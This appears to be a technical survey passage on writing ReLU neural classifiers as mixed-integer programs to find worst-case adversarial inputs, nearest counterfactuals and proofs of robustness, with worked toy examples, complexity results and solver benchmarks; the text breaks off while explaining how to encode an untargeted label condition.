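# Finding worst-case and counterfactual inputs to neural classifiers with mixed-integer programming

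## Classifiers, perturbation sets and integer programs

A neural classifier is a function, fitted to data, that assigns an input, such as an image or a loan application, one label from a fixed list. A small change to the input sometimes changes the label. Security researchers look for adversarial examples, which are inputs so close to the original that they should get the same label but don't. A rejected loan applicant would find a counterfactual more useful, which is an input close to the applicant's own data that would be approved, such as the same application with a smaller debt.

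Most search methods follow the gradient of the classifier's error and return whatever input they find. Mixed-integer programming is a technique from operations research for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Many networks translate exactly into such a problem, and a solver can then find the input sought or prove that none exists. Solving can take a very long time, and researchers disagree about when the guarantee justifies it.

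### From input to label

The last layer of a classifier computes one score, called a logit, for each label (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier outputs the argmax, the label with the largest number. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is also the label with the largest logit. A search for an input that gets a different label can therefore leave softmax out, which is convenient because exponentials cannot be written as linear constraints.

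Write zⱼ(x) for the logit of label j at input x, and let t be the true label. The margin is the largest competing logit minus the true label's logit:

m(x) = max { zⱼ(x) : j ≠ t } − zₜ(x)

The classifier mislabels the input if the margin is positive and labels it correctly if the margin is negative. A margin of zero is a tie. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which flips every sign.

Hidden layers lie between the input and the logits. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off when it is negative. The activation pattern is the on-off state of every ReLU in the network. Once the pattern is fixed, each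 ReLU either copies its input or outputs 0, so the whole network becomes a linear function plus a constant. Finding a worst-case or counterfactual input is hard because we don't know in advance which pattern it will produce.

A very small network is enough to show most of what follows. Its input is a single number x, originally 0, which may move anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units and three labels, A, B and C:

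h1 = ReLU(x − 0.5), h2 = ReLU(−x)

A = 1, B = 4·h1, C = 0.8·h2

The true label is A.

| x | h1 | h2 | A | B | C | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | A |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | A |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | tie of A and B |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | B |

B equals A at x = 0.75 and exceeds it beyond that point. C grows as x falls, but it reaches only 0.8 at the edge of the range and never exceeds A. Only three of the four possible activation patterns of the two ReLUs occur, because x cannot be both above 0.5 and below 0.

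### Which inputs count

Any search needs a rule for which changed inputs it may consider. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attach to each data point a set of allowed perturbations, which stands for what an attacker is able to do. The perturbation set S(x) is the set of inputs that result. Usually it contains every input within some distance ε of the original, and the distance is one of three norms of the change δ = x′ − x:

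‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|)

The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. In a 28-by-28 grey-scale image with brightness from 0 to 1, brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in the l∞ norm, 2.8 in the l2 norm and 78.4 in the l1 norm. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in all three, so it is the larger change under l∞ but much the smaller under l2 and l1. Carlini and Wagner use norms like these for lack of a better measure, and concede that none perfectly measures what people see as similar. A proof that no adversarial example exists applies only to the particular perturbation set it considers.

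The l∞ norm is the easiest to use in an integer program. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the l∞ set as a pair of linear inequalities for each coordinate, xᵢ − ε ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε. They also require x′ to be a valid input, so pixel values must stay within the allowed range. Their method works with any union of flat-sided regions, so the set need not be a ball. In the small network the input has one coordinate, so the three norms coincide, and with ε = 1 the set S(0) is the interval from −1 to 1.

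### Three search problems

The plainest version is a yes-or-no question about whether any allowed change alters the label:

find x′ in S(x) with m(x′) > 0

If no such x′ exists, the classifier is robust at x. Tjeng and colleagues repeat the search for every input in a test set. The adversarial error is the share of these inputs that the classifier gets wrong, either unchanged or after some allowed change. Tjeng and colleagues count a failure only when a competing logit is strictly larger than the correct class's logit. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, also count a tie as a failure.

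A yes or no gives no sense of scale. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, give the example of a network that steers a car from camera images: an engineer would like to know how far a 5% error in each pixel could turn the wheel. That calls for the worst case within the set:

maximise m(x′) subject to x′ in S(x)

Mądry and colleagues replace the margin with a training loss, such as cross-entropy, and try to maximise it using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps to increase the loss. With two labels, the choice of objective makes no difference, because cross-entropy rises whenever the margin does. With more labels, the two objectives can favour different inputs, because cross-entropy also depends on the scores of lower-ranked competing labels.

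The remaining version leaves ε open and looks for the nearest input with a different label:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to m(x′) > 0 and x′ a valid input

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed this problem for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using the l2 norm and targeting a particular wrong label. They judged the exact answer hard to compute, so they approximated it. A search for a chosen label is called *targeted*, and one that accepts any wrong label is called *untargeted*.

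The problems are closely related. The sign of the largest margin determines the answer to the yes-or-no question, and so does comparing the smallest distance with ε. Conversely, a program that returns only yes or no can approximate the smallest distance by testing successive values of ε, halving the interval each time. Strong and colleagues object that this repeats a lot of demanding computation, and instead build the optimisation into the search.

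### Linear programs, switches and bounds

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression of real variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Known algorithms solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A mixed-integer program (MIP) also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. For networks these are nearly always 0-1 variables, each recording whether one ReLU is off or on. The network's weights are constants in the problem, as *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out, so everything except the 0-1 restriction is linear.

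Letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1 gives the relaxation, which is a linear program. It keeps every true solution but adds many that make no sense, such as a ReLU that is one-third on. For a maximisation, the relaxed optimum is therefore at least as high as the true one.

Branch and bound uses this fact to avoid trying every combination of switches. We can show the steps on a toy problem, maximising 6a + 5b, where a and b are each 0 or 1 and 3a + 3b ≤ 4.

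1. The relaxation gives a = 1 and b = 1/3, worth about 7.67. Nothing can beat that value, but b is not a whole number.
2. The search branches on b. With b = 0 the relaxation gives a = 1, worth 6, and this is a genuine solution. With b = 1 it gives a = 1/3, worth 7, so something better than 6 might still be there.
3. The search branches on a within the part where b = 1. Setting a = 0 yields 5, which is worse than 6, and a = 1 breaks the constraint. No part is left, and 6 is the optimum.

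The incumbent is the best genuine solution found so far, and the bound is the highest value that the search has not yet ruled out. The gap is the difference between the two. After step 2, the incumbent was worth 6 and the bound was 7, so the gap was 1. *A Study of Learning Search Approximation in Mixed Integer Branch and Bound* (2020) notes that the gap never widens during a run. When it reaches zero, the incumbent is optimal. The search above never examined a = b = 0. A problem with n switches has 2ⁿ combinations, so the method is practical only if the bounds are tight enough to discard most of them in groups.

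*Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Scavuzzo, Lodi and colleagues, 2024) describes what solvers such as Gurobi, CPLEX and SCIP add to basic branch and bound. They simplify the problem beforehand, add inequalities (cutting planes) that tighten the relaxation without excluding any solution of the original problem, and run quick heuristics to find a good incumbent early. The choice of branching variable has a very large effect on speed.

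Scavuzzo and colleagues also explain that SCIP reports the relative gap as the difference between incumbent and bound divided by the smaller of their absolute values, or as infinite if the two have opposite signs. In a search for the largest margin, opposite signs mean that the best input found so far has a negative margin but the bound is still positive, so the search has neither found an adversarial example nor ruled one out. An infinite gap at that point is no reason for alarm, and it is more useful to watch the signs. Someone who needs only a yes or no can also stop before finding the largest margin. Bunel and colleagues start the search as if it already had an incumbent of zero, so that it discards any part of the search space that cannot contain a violation.

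A search is complete if, given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. Branch and bound on an exact encoding is complete. PGD is incomplete because it can find an adversarial example but can never prove that there is none. Methods that rely on a relaxation alone are also incomplete, since they prove robustness for some inputs and leave the rest undecided. Tjeng and colleagues observe that under a time limit a complete method, like an incomplete one, resolves only a fraction of its cases, although more time will settle more of them. Even an unfinished run of branch and bound gives a range for the largest margin, which must lie between the incumbent's value and the bound.

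### What NP-completeness settles

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a yes answer can be checked quickly, given the right evidence. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints and produces an output that also meets given linear constraints.

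Their argument builds a network from a logical formula. The 3-SAT problem is to set variables to true or false so that every clause, a group of three variables or negated variables, contains at least one true entry. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can compute a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃: 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if any entry is 1, and 0 if none is. The sum of the clause outputs is the number of satisfied clauses, so an input satisfies the formula if this sum equals the total number of clauses.

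Network inputs are real numbers, so Katz and colleagues needed a further device to hold them close to 0 or 1. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found this part of the proof faulty. The device accepts 0.5, and with every input at 0.5 the three entries of each clause add up to 1.5, so every formula appears solvable. Sälzer and Lange repaired this fault and a gap in the proof that the problem belongs to NP, so the theorem still holds. They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

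*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether an l∞ ball around an input contains a point with a different label is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers. The same holds for the l1 and l2 norms and for targeted attacks. Attacking a classifier is therefore hard even though it is a narrower task than checking arbitrary linear properties. Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete. Anyone can verify an adversarial example by running the classifier on it, but nobody knows of a short certificate that works for every robust input.

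No algorithm is fast on every ReLU network unless P equals NP. Whether P equals NP was still unknown in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Depth and the number of inputs both add to the difficulty. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) considers a network with ℓ layers (counting the output layer), at most n units in each hidden layer, and d inputs. Such a network has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, and a program can go through them one by one. The number of regions is polynomial in n if ℓ and d are fixed, and enumerating them is quite feasible for a handful of inputs. For a 784-pixel image, the exponent is at least 784. The paper shows that essentially no algorithm is faster than this enumeration in the worst case, on the common assumption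 that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

These results do not imply that the search is slow on a particular trained network. Marro and Lombardi say that their proof picks networks to encode formulas, regardless of how likely training is to produce them. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that hard cases can survive small random changes to the weights. The proof uses one-hidden-layer networks with weights between −1 and 1 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight. The difference in output between solvable and unsolvable formulas grows in proportion to the number of clauses m, and so does the combined effect of the noise. At this noise level the difference is larger, and the chance that noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8). Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks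 are hard.

Experience with trained networks is more encouraging than the theory. Katz and colleagues expected poor worst-case behaviour but found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during a search. Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because they could use simple bounds to show that most of the ReLUs stay on, or stay off, over the whole perturbation set. Only the remaining ReLUs, called unstable, need a switch, and if their number is bounded, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. On one classifier of handwritten digits, with an l∞ limit of 0.1, the solver of Tjeng and colleagues explored fewer than two nodes of the search tree per image on average, and none for the median image. That network was trained with a method designed to make robustness provable, so it was probably an easy case.

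## Exact search: writing the network as a mixed-integer program

### The case for complete search

Tjeng and colleagues argue that heuristic attacks alone cannot show that a defence works, because an attack can fail even when the classifier is not robust. They cite defences that looked successful until a new kind of attack broke them. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated several published defences by designing loss functions aimed at each one. A year later, they and Anish Athalye defeated more defences, which had held up because their gradients were of little use to an attacker.

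Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2018), set the same standard by requiring a proof that no counterexample can exist, "and not simply that none could be found". They borrow the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows "the presence, not the absence of bugs".

Methods that rely only on a relaxation give proofs, but often weak ones. On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues compared the true distance to the nearest adversarial example with the distance that such methods could certify as safe. In the l∞ norm, the best certified distance was less than half the true one, so a network robust to changes of 0.1 would be certified only for changes below 0.05. The comparison somewhat understates how well relaxations can perform, because nobody had trained these networks to be certified that way.

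Gradient methods can also fail on very small problems. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, searched for the images that maximise the output of individual hidden units in a digit classifier with only 24 hidden ReLUs. An integer program found the best image for each unit within a second. Their gradient method often found no image that meaningfully activated the unit. A ReLU that is off has a gradient of zero, so a gradient step has no direction to follow. The gradient code was preliminary, and a carefully tuned attack would probably have done better.

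### One 0-1 variable per ReLU

If every activation function in a network is piecewise linear, so is the whole network, and so is any optimisation problem that contains it. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) starts from this fact. Many layers are linear and enter the program as equations. Tjeng and colleagues list fully connected and convolutional layers, average pooling, and the shortcut connections of residual networks. Batch normalisation and dropout are also linear after training. ReLUs are harder to encode because they are only piecewise linear.

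Let z be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and y its output, and suppose we know numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u over the whole perturbation set. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off and y = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always on and y = z. Neither case needs a switch. That leaves the unstable units, with l < 0 < u. Kronqvist (2024), in the lecture *Building upon MIP and "classical" optimization techniques*, begins with the two possibilities for such a unit:

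off: y = 0 and z ≤ 0

on: y = z and z ≥ 0

The program has to enforce one of these and suspend the other. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, makes the choice. After we remove the redundant constraints, four remain:

1. y ≥ 0
2. y ≥ z
3. y ≤ u·a
4. y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, constraint 3 becomes y ≤ 0, which together with constraint 1 gives y = 0. Constraint 2 then requires z ≤ 0, so the unit is off. Constraint 4 becomes y ≤ z − l and excludes nothing, since z − l is never negative.

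Now suppose a = 1. Constraint 4 becomes y ≤ z, which together with constraint 2 gives y = z. Constraint 1 then requires z ≥ 0. Constraint 3 becomes y ≤ u, which is true anyway. When z = 0, the solver may pick either value of a, and y is 0 in either case.

Operations researchers call this a big-M encoding, where M is a constant large enough that a constraint has no effect when it should not apply. Here the constants are u and −l. Larger constants would still give the right answer but would make the relaxation looser.

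To see why, let a take any value between 0 and 1. Constraint 3 then requires a ≥ y/u, and constraint 4 requires a ≤ (z − l − y)/(−l). A suitable a exists if the first limit is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, this inequality describes a triangle in the plane of z and y with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph of the ReLU makes up two of its sides, and the third joins the ends of the graph. The triangle is therefore the convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. Any linear constraint on z and y that removed part of the triangle would also remove points on the graph. The triangle's area is −l·u/2, so tighter bounds shrink it.

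That result holds for one unit considered alone. Tjeng and colleagues point out that z is a weighted sum of earlier variables, and that constraints using the bounds on those variables can tighten the relaxation further. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) develops such constraints.

Fischetti and Jo write the ReLU slightly differently, splitting z into a positive part y and a negative part s, so that z = y − s with y and s both at least 0. Adding the same amount to y and s leaves z unchanged, so they use a switch to force one of the two to be 0, which makes the split unique. Minimising y + s would also make it unique, but would change the function the network computes.

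They also note that feasible solutions to these programs are easy to find, at least while the program puts no condition on the output, although finding one is often hard in problems with many switches. Any allowed input gives a feasible solution, because running the network forward on it determines every other variable. Picking the switches at random does not work, because there may be no input that produces them. A gradient method can therefore supply an input that gives the solver a good first incumbent to improve.

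### Maxima, distances and other models

A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of several inputs, y = max(x₁, …, xₘ). Let lᵢ and uᵢ be the bounds on xᵢ. Tjeng and colleagues first find the largest of the lower bounds. An input whose upper bound does not exceed this number can never be the only maximum, so they drop it. Each remaining input gets a 0-1 variable aᵢ, and exactly one of these variables equals 1:

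y ≥ xᵢ for every i

y ≤ xᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)·(Uᵢ − lᵢ) for every i

a₁ + … + aₘ = 1

Here Uᵢ is the largest upper bound among the other inputs. If aᵢ = 1, the first two lines give y = xᵢ. If aᵢ = 0, the second line has no effect, because its right-hand side is at least Uᵢ.

For example, take four inputs with ranges 0 to 1, 2 to 5, 3 to 4, and −1 to 2.5. The largest lower bound is 3, so the first and last inputs cannot be the maximum because neither can exceed 2.5. The program needs to choose only between the other two. The same approach can pick out the strongest competing label, although there are other ways to encode a wanted label.

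If the aim is to find the nearest adversarial example, the objective is a norm of the change, and the three usual norms need no extra 0-1 variables. For the l1 norm, the program adds a variable δⱼ for each coordinate:

minimise δ₁ + … + δₙ subject to δⱼ ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and δⱼ ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ

Minimising pushes each δⱼ down until it equals the absolute change. For the l∞ norm, a single variable replaces all the δⱼ and ends up equal to the largest absolute change. The l2 norm needs no auxiliary variables, because minimising the sum of squares (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)² gives the same answer as minimising its square root. But this objective is quadratic, so the solver must handle mixed-integer quadratic programs.

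Fischetti and Jo used the l1 norm to turn each digit d into d + 5, or d − 5 for digits above 4. They required the new digit's output to be at least 20% larger than any other. Changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough. When they capped the change to each pixel at 0.2, the solver had to alter more pixels. The cap required one extra inequality per pixel, and they present the ability to add such constraints as an advantage over earlier attacks.

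Several other kinds of model also have exact encodings. In a binarised network, each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether its weighted sum reaches a threshold, so the output can serve as the switch. *An Integer Programming Approach to Deep Neural Networks with Binary Activation Functions* (2020) writes such networks as an integer program to train them. Training is harder than searching for an input because the weights are unknown and the program contains products of variables. A quantised network rounds its values to a fixed grid, and an integer variable can record the grid point. A tree ensemble adds up the scores of many decision trees. Switches record the outcome of each test and select one leaf in each tree, which makes the total score linear. Justin, Sun and colleagues cite work on verifying both binarised networks and tree ensembles in this way in their tutorial *Mixed-Integer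 Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* (2025).

Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh have no exact encoding with linear constraints. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) approximates one such function, the arctangent. It uses a quadratic formula with an error below 0.0038 between −1 and 1, and a standard identity to bring inputs outside that range into it. The program then permits every value within the error bounds. If this looser program has no solution, neither does the exact one, so a proof of robustness still holds. But an input that the solver returns may be a false alarm, so it has to be checked on the real network. The attention layers of language models also need approximation, because they apply softmax in the middle of the network and multiply together quantities that both depend on the input.

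### Solving the small network

We can now find the smallest change from x = 0 that alters the label in the small network, where A = 1 and B = 4·h1. The logit of C never exceeds 0.8, so bounds alone rule that label out, and h2 drops out of the problem with it. The sum entering h1 is x − 0.5, which lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so h1 is unstable and needs a switch a. The full program is:

minimise d

subject to d ≥ x, d ≥ −x, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

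h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x − 0.5

h1 ≤ 0.5·a, h1 ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5·(1 − a)

4·h1 ≥ 1

a = 0 or 1

The condition 4·h1 ≥ 1 means that B is greater than or equal to A. Solvers do not handle strict inequalities, so the program counts a tie as a change of label.

1. The relaxation finds x = 0, h1 = 0.25 and a = 0.5, at a distance of 0. The solution is not genuine, because the real network gives h1 = 0 at x = 0. So far the solver knows only that the distance is at least 0.
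2. The solver branches on a. With a = 0 the constraints force h1 = 0, which contradicts 4·h1 ≥ 1. This branch is infeasible.
3. With a = 1 they force h1 = x − 0.5. The condition on B becomes x − 0.5 ≥ 0.25, so x is at least 0.75. The smallest distance in this branch is 0.75.

No other branch remains, so 0.75 is the exact answer.

The bounds matter more when we search for the worst case. Suppose we want the largest value of B − A with x between −1 and 1. With the bounds −1.5 and 0.5, the relaxation gives h1 = 0.5 at x = 1, and B − A = 1. This is the true maximum, and the solver does not need to branch.

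Replacing the bounds with −10 and 10 keeps the encoding correct, since x − 0.5 still lies between them. At x = 1, however, the last two constraints on h1 become h1 ≤ 10·a and h1 ≤ 0.5 + 10·(1 − a). With a = 0.525, both allow h1 = 5.25, and the relaxed maximum of B − A rises from 1 to 20. A single branching step corrects this here, but in a network with hundreds of switches, a solver might need an enormous number of them.

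### Computing the bounds

Tjeng and colleagues describe three ways to compute the bounds l and u. The fastest is interval arithmetic, which uses only the bounds on the previous layer. For the upper bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper bound of its input and each negative weight by the lower bound. For the lower bound, it does the reverse. The result is exact in the first layer for an l∞ perturbation set, because the inputs can vary independently.

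In later layers the units depend on the same inputs, and interval arithmetic does not account for this. Suppose we add a second-layer unit, ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1.2), to the small network. Here h1 can reach 0.5 and h2 can reach 1, but they are never on together, so their sum never exceeds 1. The new unit's input therefore never exceeds −0.2, and the unit is always off. Interval arithmetic adds the two separate maximums and gives an upper bound of 0.3 on the input, so the unit seems to need a switch.

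A linear program can detect this. It includes the constraints of all the earlier layers, relaxes their switches, and maximises the sum. In the example, the two triangles give h1 ≤ 0.25·(x + 1) and h2 ≤ 0.5·(1 − x). Adding these gives h1 + h2 ≤ 0.75 − 0.25·x, which has a maximum of 1 at x = −1. The linear program therefore gives the correct bound of −0.2. This requires solving up to two linear programs for each unit, one for each bound.

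The third method keeps the earlier switches as whole numbers and solves an integer program for each bound. This gives the best possible bounds but can be very slow. Tjeng and colleagues note that even an unfinished run leaves a valid bound, though perhaps a loose one, whereas Cheng and colleagues believed the solver had to finish.

Better bounds take longer to compute but usually shorten the main search. Tjeng and colleagues therefore use progressive tightening, which applies a fast method first and a slower one only where a tighter bound could still improve the encoding. Once interval arithmetic shows that a ReLU is always off, the encoding is y = 0, whether the sum stays below −0.2 or below −2. Similarly, in max-pooling, an input whose upper bound is below another input's lower bound can't be the maximum, so its bounds need no further refinement. In their experiments, they used interval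 arithmetic first, then linear programs where it could not determine the sign of a sum.

### The first encodings

Several groups wrote ReLU networks as integer programs in 2017, with different aims and very different bounds. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) showed that a network can produce an output in a forbidden set if and only if the corresponding integer program has a solution. Their main example was a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. In one query, they checked whether any state in a given range, with the pole leaning right, would fail to make the controller strongly prefer a push to the right. The solver found no such state, which proves that the controller strongly prefers that push in every state in the range. Their encoding uses the same "sufficiently large" M for every unit.

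*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) combines integer programming with gradient ascent. Its tool, Sherlock, climbs the gradient from a random allowed input until it stops making progress. The solver then checks whether any allowed input gives an output higher by at least a small tolerance. If one does, Sherlock climbs again from that input; otherwise, the current output plus the tolerance is a proven upper limit. Each repeat raises the output by at least the tolerance, so the process must end.

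Sherlock's results show that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyze. Sherlock found the output range of a network with two inputs and 1,500 ReLUs in under ten minutes. But on 100 random networks with ten inputs, 250 ReLUs and half of their connections present, it finished none within 20 minutes. Dutta and colleagues also took M to be very large, though they note that it can be estimated from the weights and a box around the allowed inputs.

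Cheng and colleagues gave each unit its own M, computed by interval arithmetic, and set l = −M and u = M. On a digit classifier with 100 hidden units, one proof of robustness took 478 seconds with M set to 10,000 everywhere and 187 seconds with interval bounds. It took 35 seconds when small integer programs over neighbouring layers supplied the bounds and the solver branched on early layers first. In another case, interval bounds raised the time from 517 to 764 seconds. The small integer programs also slowed down easy cases, one of them from 0.3 to 19 seconds. Cheng and colleagues accepted this slowdown because they cared most about hard cases.

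They also took on a larger problem than most later work, which starts from one image. They searched across all inputs that the network confidently assigns to a given label for the smallest change that could undermine that classification. The original input is therefore also a variable, and the program contains the network twice. For a simulated driving controller with 70 hidden units, the hardest case they report took about 37 minutes with heavy parallel computing.

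Of the four groups, only Fischetti and Jo used separate constants for the two sides of each ReLU. They computed these constants by solving two integer programs per unit, allowing up to five minutes for each. This raised the share of problems solved within five minutes from 24% to 98% on a digit classifier with 54 hidden units, and from 7% to 67% on one with 70. These figures exclude the time spent computing the constants, but the same constants work for every later problem on the same network. Problems on networks with fewer than 200 hidden units could still take an hour or more.

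The bounds are reusable because they cover every valid image, but this also makes them looser than they need to be. Someone who only considers changes of up to 0.1 per pixel can compute much tighter bounds, but must recompute them for each image. Tjeng and colleagues used these tighter bounds, and they say that none of the four earlier encodings did. The estimate that Dutta and colleagues mention is a partial exception, since it depends on the allowed inputs.

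| Encoding | Constants in the ReLU constraints | Inputs the bounds cover |
|---|---|---|
| Lomuscio and Maganti | One large M for all units | Not specified |
| Dutta and colleagues | One large M for all units | Optional estimate from a box around the allowed inputs |
| Cheng and colleagues | One M per unit, the same on both sides | Whole input range |
| Fischetti and Jo | Separate constants on each side | Whole input range |
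| Tjeng and colleagues | Separate l and u for each unit | Perturbation set only |

### What the bounds save

The small network shows how much the choice of region for computing bounds can matter. If x is restricted to values between −0.7 and 0.7, bounds computed for that interval give h1 ≤ 0.2, so B is at most 0.8, and interval arithmetic alone proves that the label stays A. If the bounds are instead computed for the full range from −1 to 1, the relaxation allows h1 to be 0.425 at x = 0.7. B can then reach 1.7 in the relaxation, so the solver has to branch to prove that the label stays A.

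Tjeng and colleagues measured such effects by removing one feature of their method at a time. They checked a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs on every test image, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. Times are averages per image, in seconds.

| Feature removed | Computing bounds | Main search | Total | Search nodes | Images timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.9 | 0% |
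| Progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds for the restricted region | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 0.47% |
| Separate l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 3.0% |

The full method spends nearly all its time computing bounds, and the main search is almost instant. Without progressive tightening, the method uses linear programs from the start, which produces an equally good encoding but takes about twice as long.

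Reusing bounds for the whole input range saves about 2 seconds of preparation per image but adds 56 seconds of search. The 57.96 seconds exclude the one-off 3,593 seconds needed to compute the reusable bounds. Over the 10,000 test images, this adds about a third of a second per image, which hardly changes the comparison.

The last row replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. A ReLU whose input stays between 3 and 5 then has bounds of −5 and 5, so it is treated as unstable although it is always on. The average time per image rises from 3.52 seconds to more than an hour. Most of the extra time is spent computing bounds, probably because loose constraints in the early layers leave far more units that need linear programs.

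The four earlier groups had not released their code, so Tjeng and colleagues used these results to estimate how the older encodings would compare. They expected their own encoding to be at least ten times faster than Fischetti and Jo's and several orders of magnitude faster than the other three. They based this estimate on one network, probably an easy one. The evidence that their encoding is faster is convincing, since the same mechanism operates in the small network, but the speedups could be quite different on other networks.

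The choice of solver also matters, though less. On the same task, the commercial solver Gurobi took 3.52 seconds per image, while the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK took 18.92 and 35.78 seconds. GLPK also ran out of time on almost 4% of the images.

### Why equal networks take unequal time

Even with the best encoding, solving time varies widely from one network to another. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* notes that the training procedure can greatly affect how well optimisation works. Tjeng and colleagues, for example, checked two digit classifiers with the same architecture. One took 3.52 seconds per image and had 121 unstable ReLUs on average, while the other took 135.74 seconds and had 546.

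| Digit classifier | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Competing labels ruled out by bounds | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained with linear-programming bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 of 9 | 3.52 |
| Small convolutional, trained on PGD attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 of 9 | 135.74 |
| Large convolutional, trained with linear-programming bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 of 9 | 46.33 |
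| Fully connected, trained on PGD attacks | 400 | 55 | 4.8 of 9 | 3.69 |
| Fully connected, trained with semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 0 of 9 | 312.43 |

The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to solve time. The slowest network in the table has 500 ReLUs, and one with almost a hundred times as many takes about a seventh of the time. The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't explain the difference either, because it is similar in both networks. One difference between them is how many labels the bounds can rule out, as they ruled out C in the small network. For the slow network, the bounds ruled out none, so the solver had to consider all nine competing labels.

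That network also had many weights close to zero, which make the program larger and can cause numerical trouble. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and 25% of those in the second to exactly zero. The average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images that timed out fell from 16% to 3%. The test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. However, a proof about the modified network does not carry over to the original.

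These counts help reconcile conflicting statements about how far the method scales. Kronqvist says that the big-M encoding works well for networks of a few hundred units, and that the relaxation gets worse as networks grow larger and deeper. Justin and colleagues judge that weak relaxations keep direct integer programming from scaling to practical sizes. Yet Tjeng and colleagues checked an image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, their largest network, in 15 seconds per image, and only 0.31% of the images timed out. On average, only 1,906 of its ReLUs were unstable. In the digit classifiers, "a few hundred" describes the number of unstable units much better than the total number of units. The large network was also a poor classifier, mislabelling 73% of the unaltered test images.

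## Encoding which label must win

Once the ReLUs are encoded, the program can compute every logit for any allowed input. It still needs a condition on the logits to specify which label the input should get. Linear inequalities are enough to make a chosen label win, but making the true label lose takes extra 0-1 variables or several separate programs, because any of the other labels could beat it.

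### A chosen label or any wrong label

Suppose a classifier has K labels and we want an input that gets label k. Its logit must be the largest, so it must match or beat each of the others:

zₖ ≥ zⱼ for every j ≠ k

All K − 1 inequalities must hold at once, and they need no new binary variables. A loan model that only approves or rejects needs a single inequality.

An untargeted search asks only that the true label t lose. One competitor is enough, but we don't know in advance which one it will be:

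zⱼ > zₜ for at least one j ≠ t

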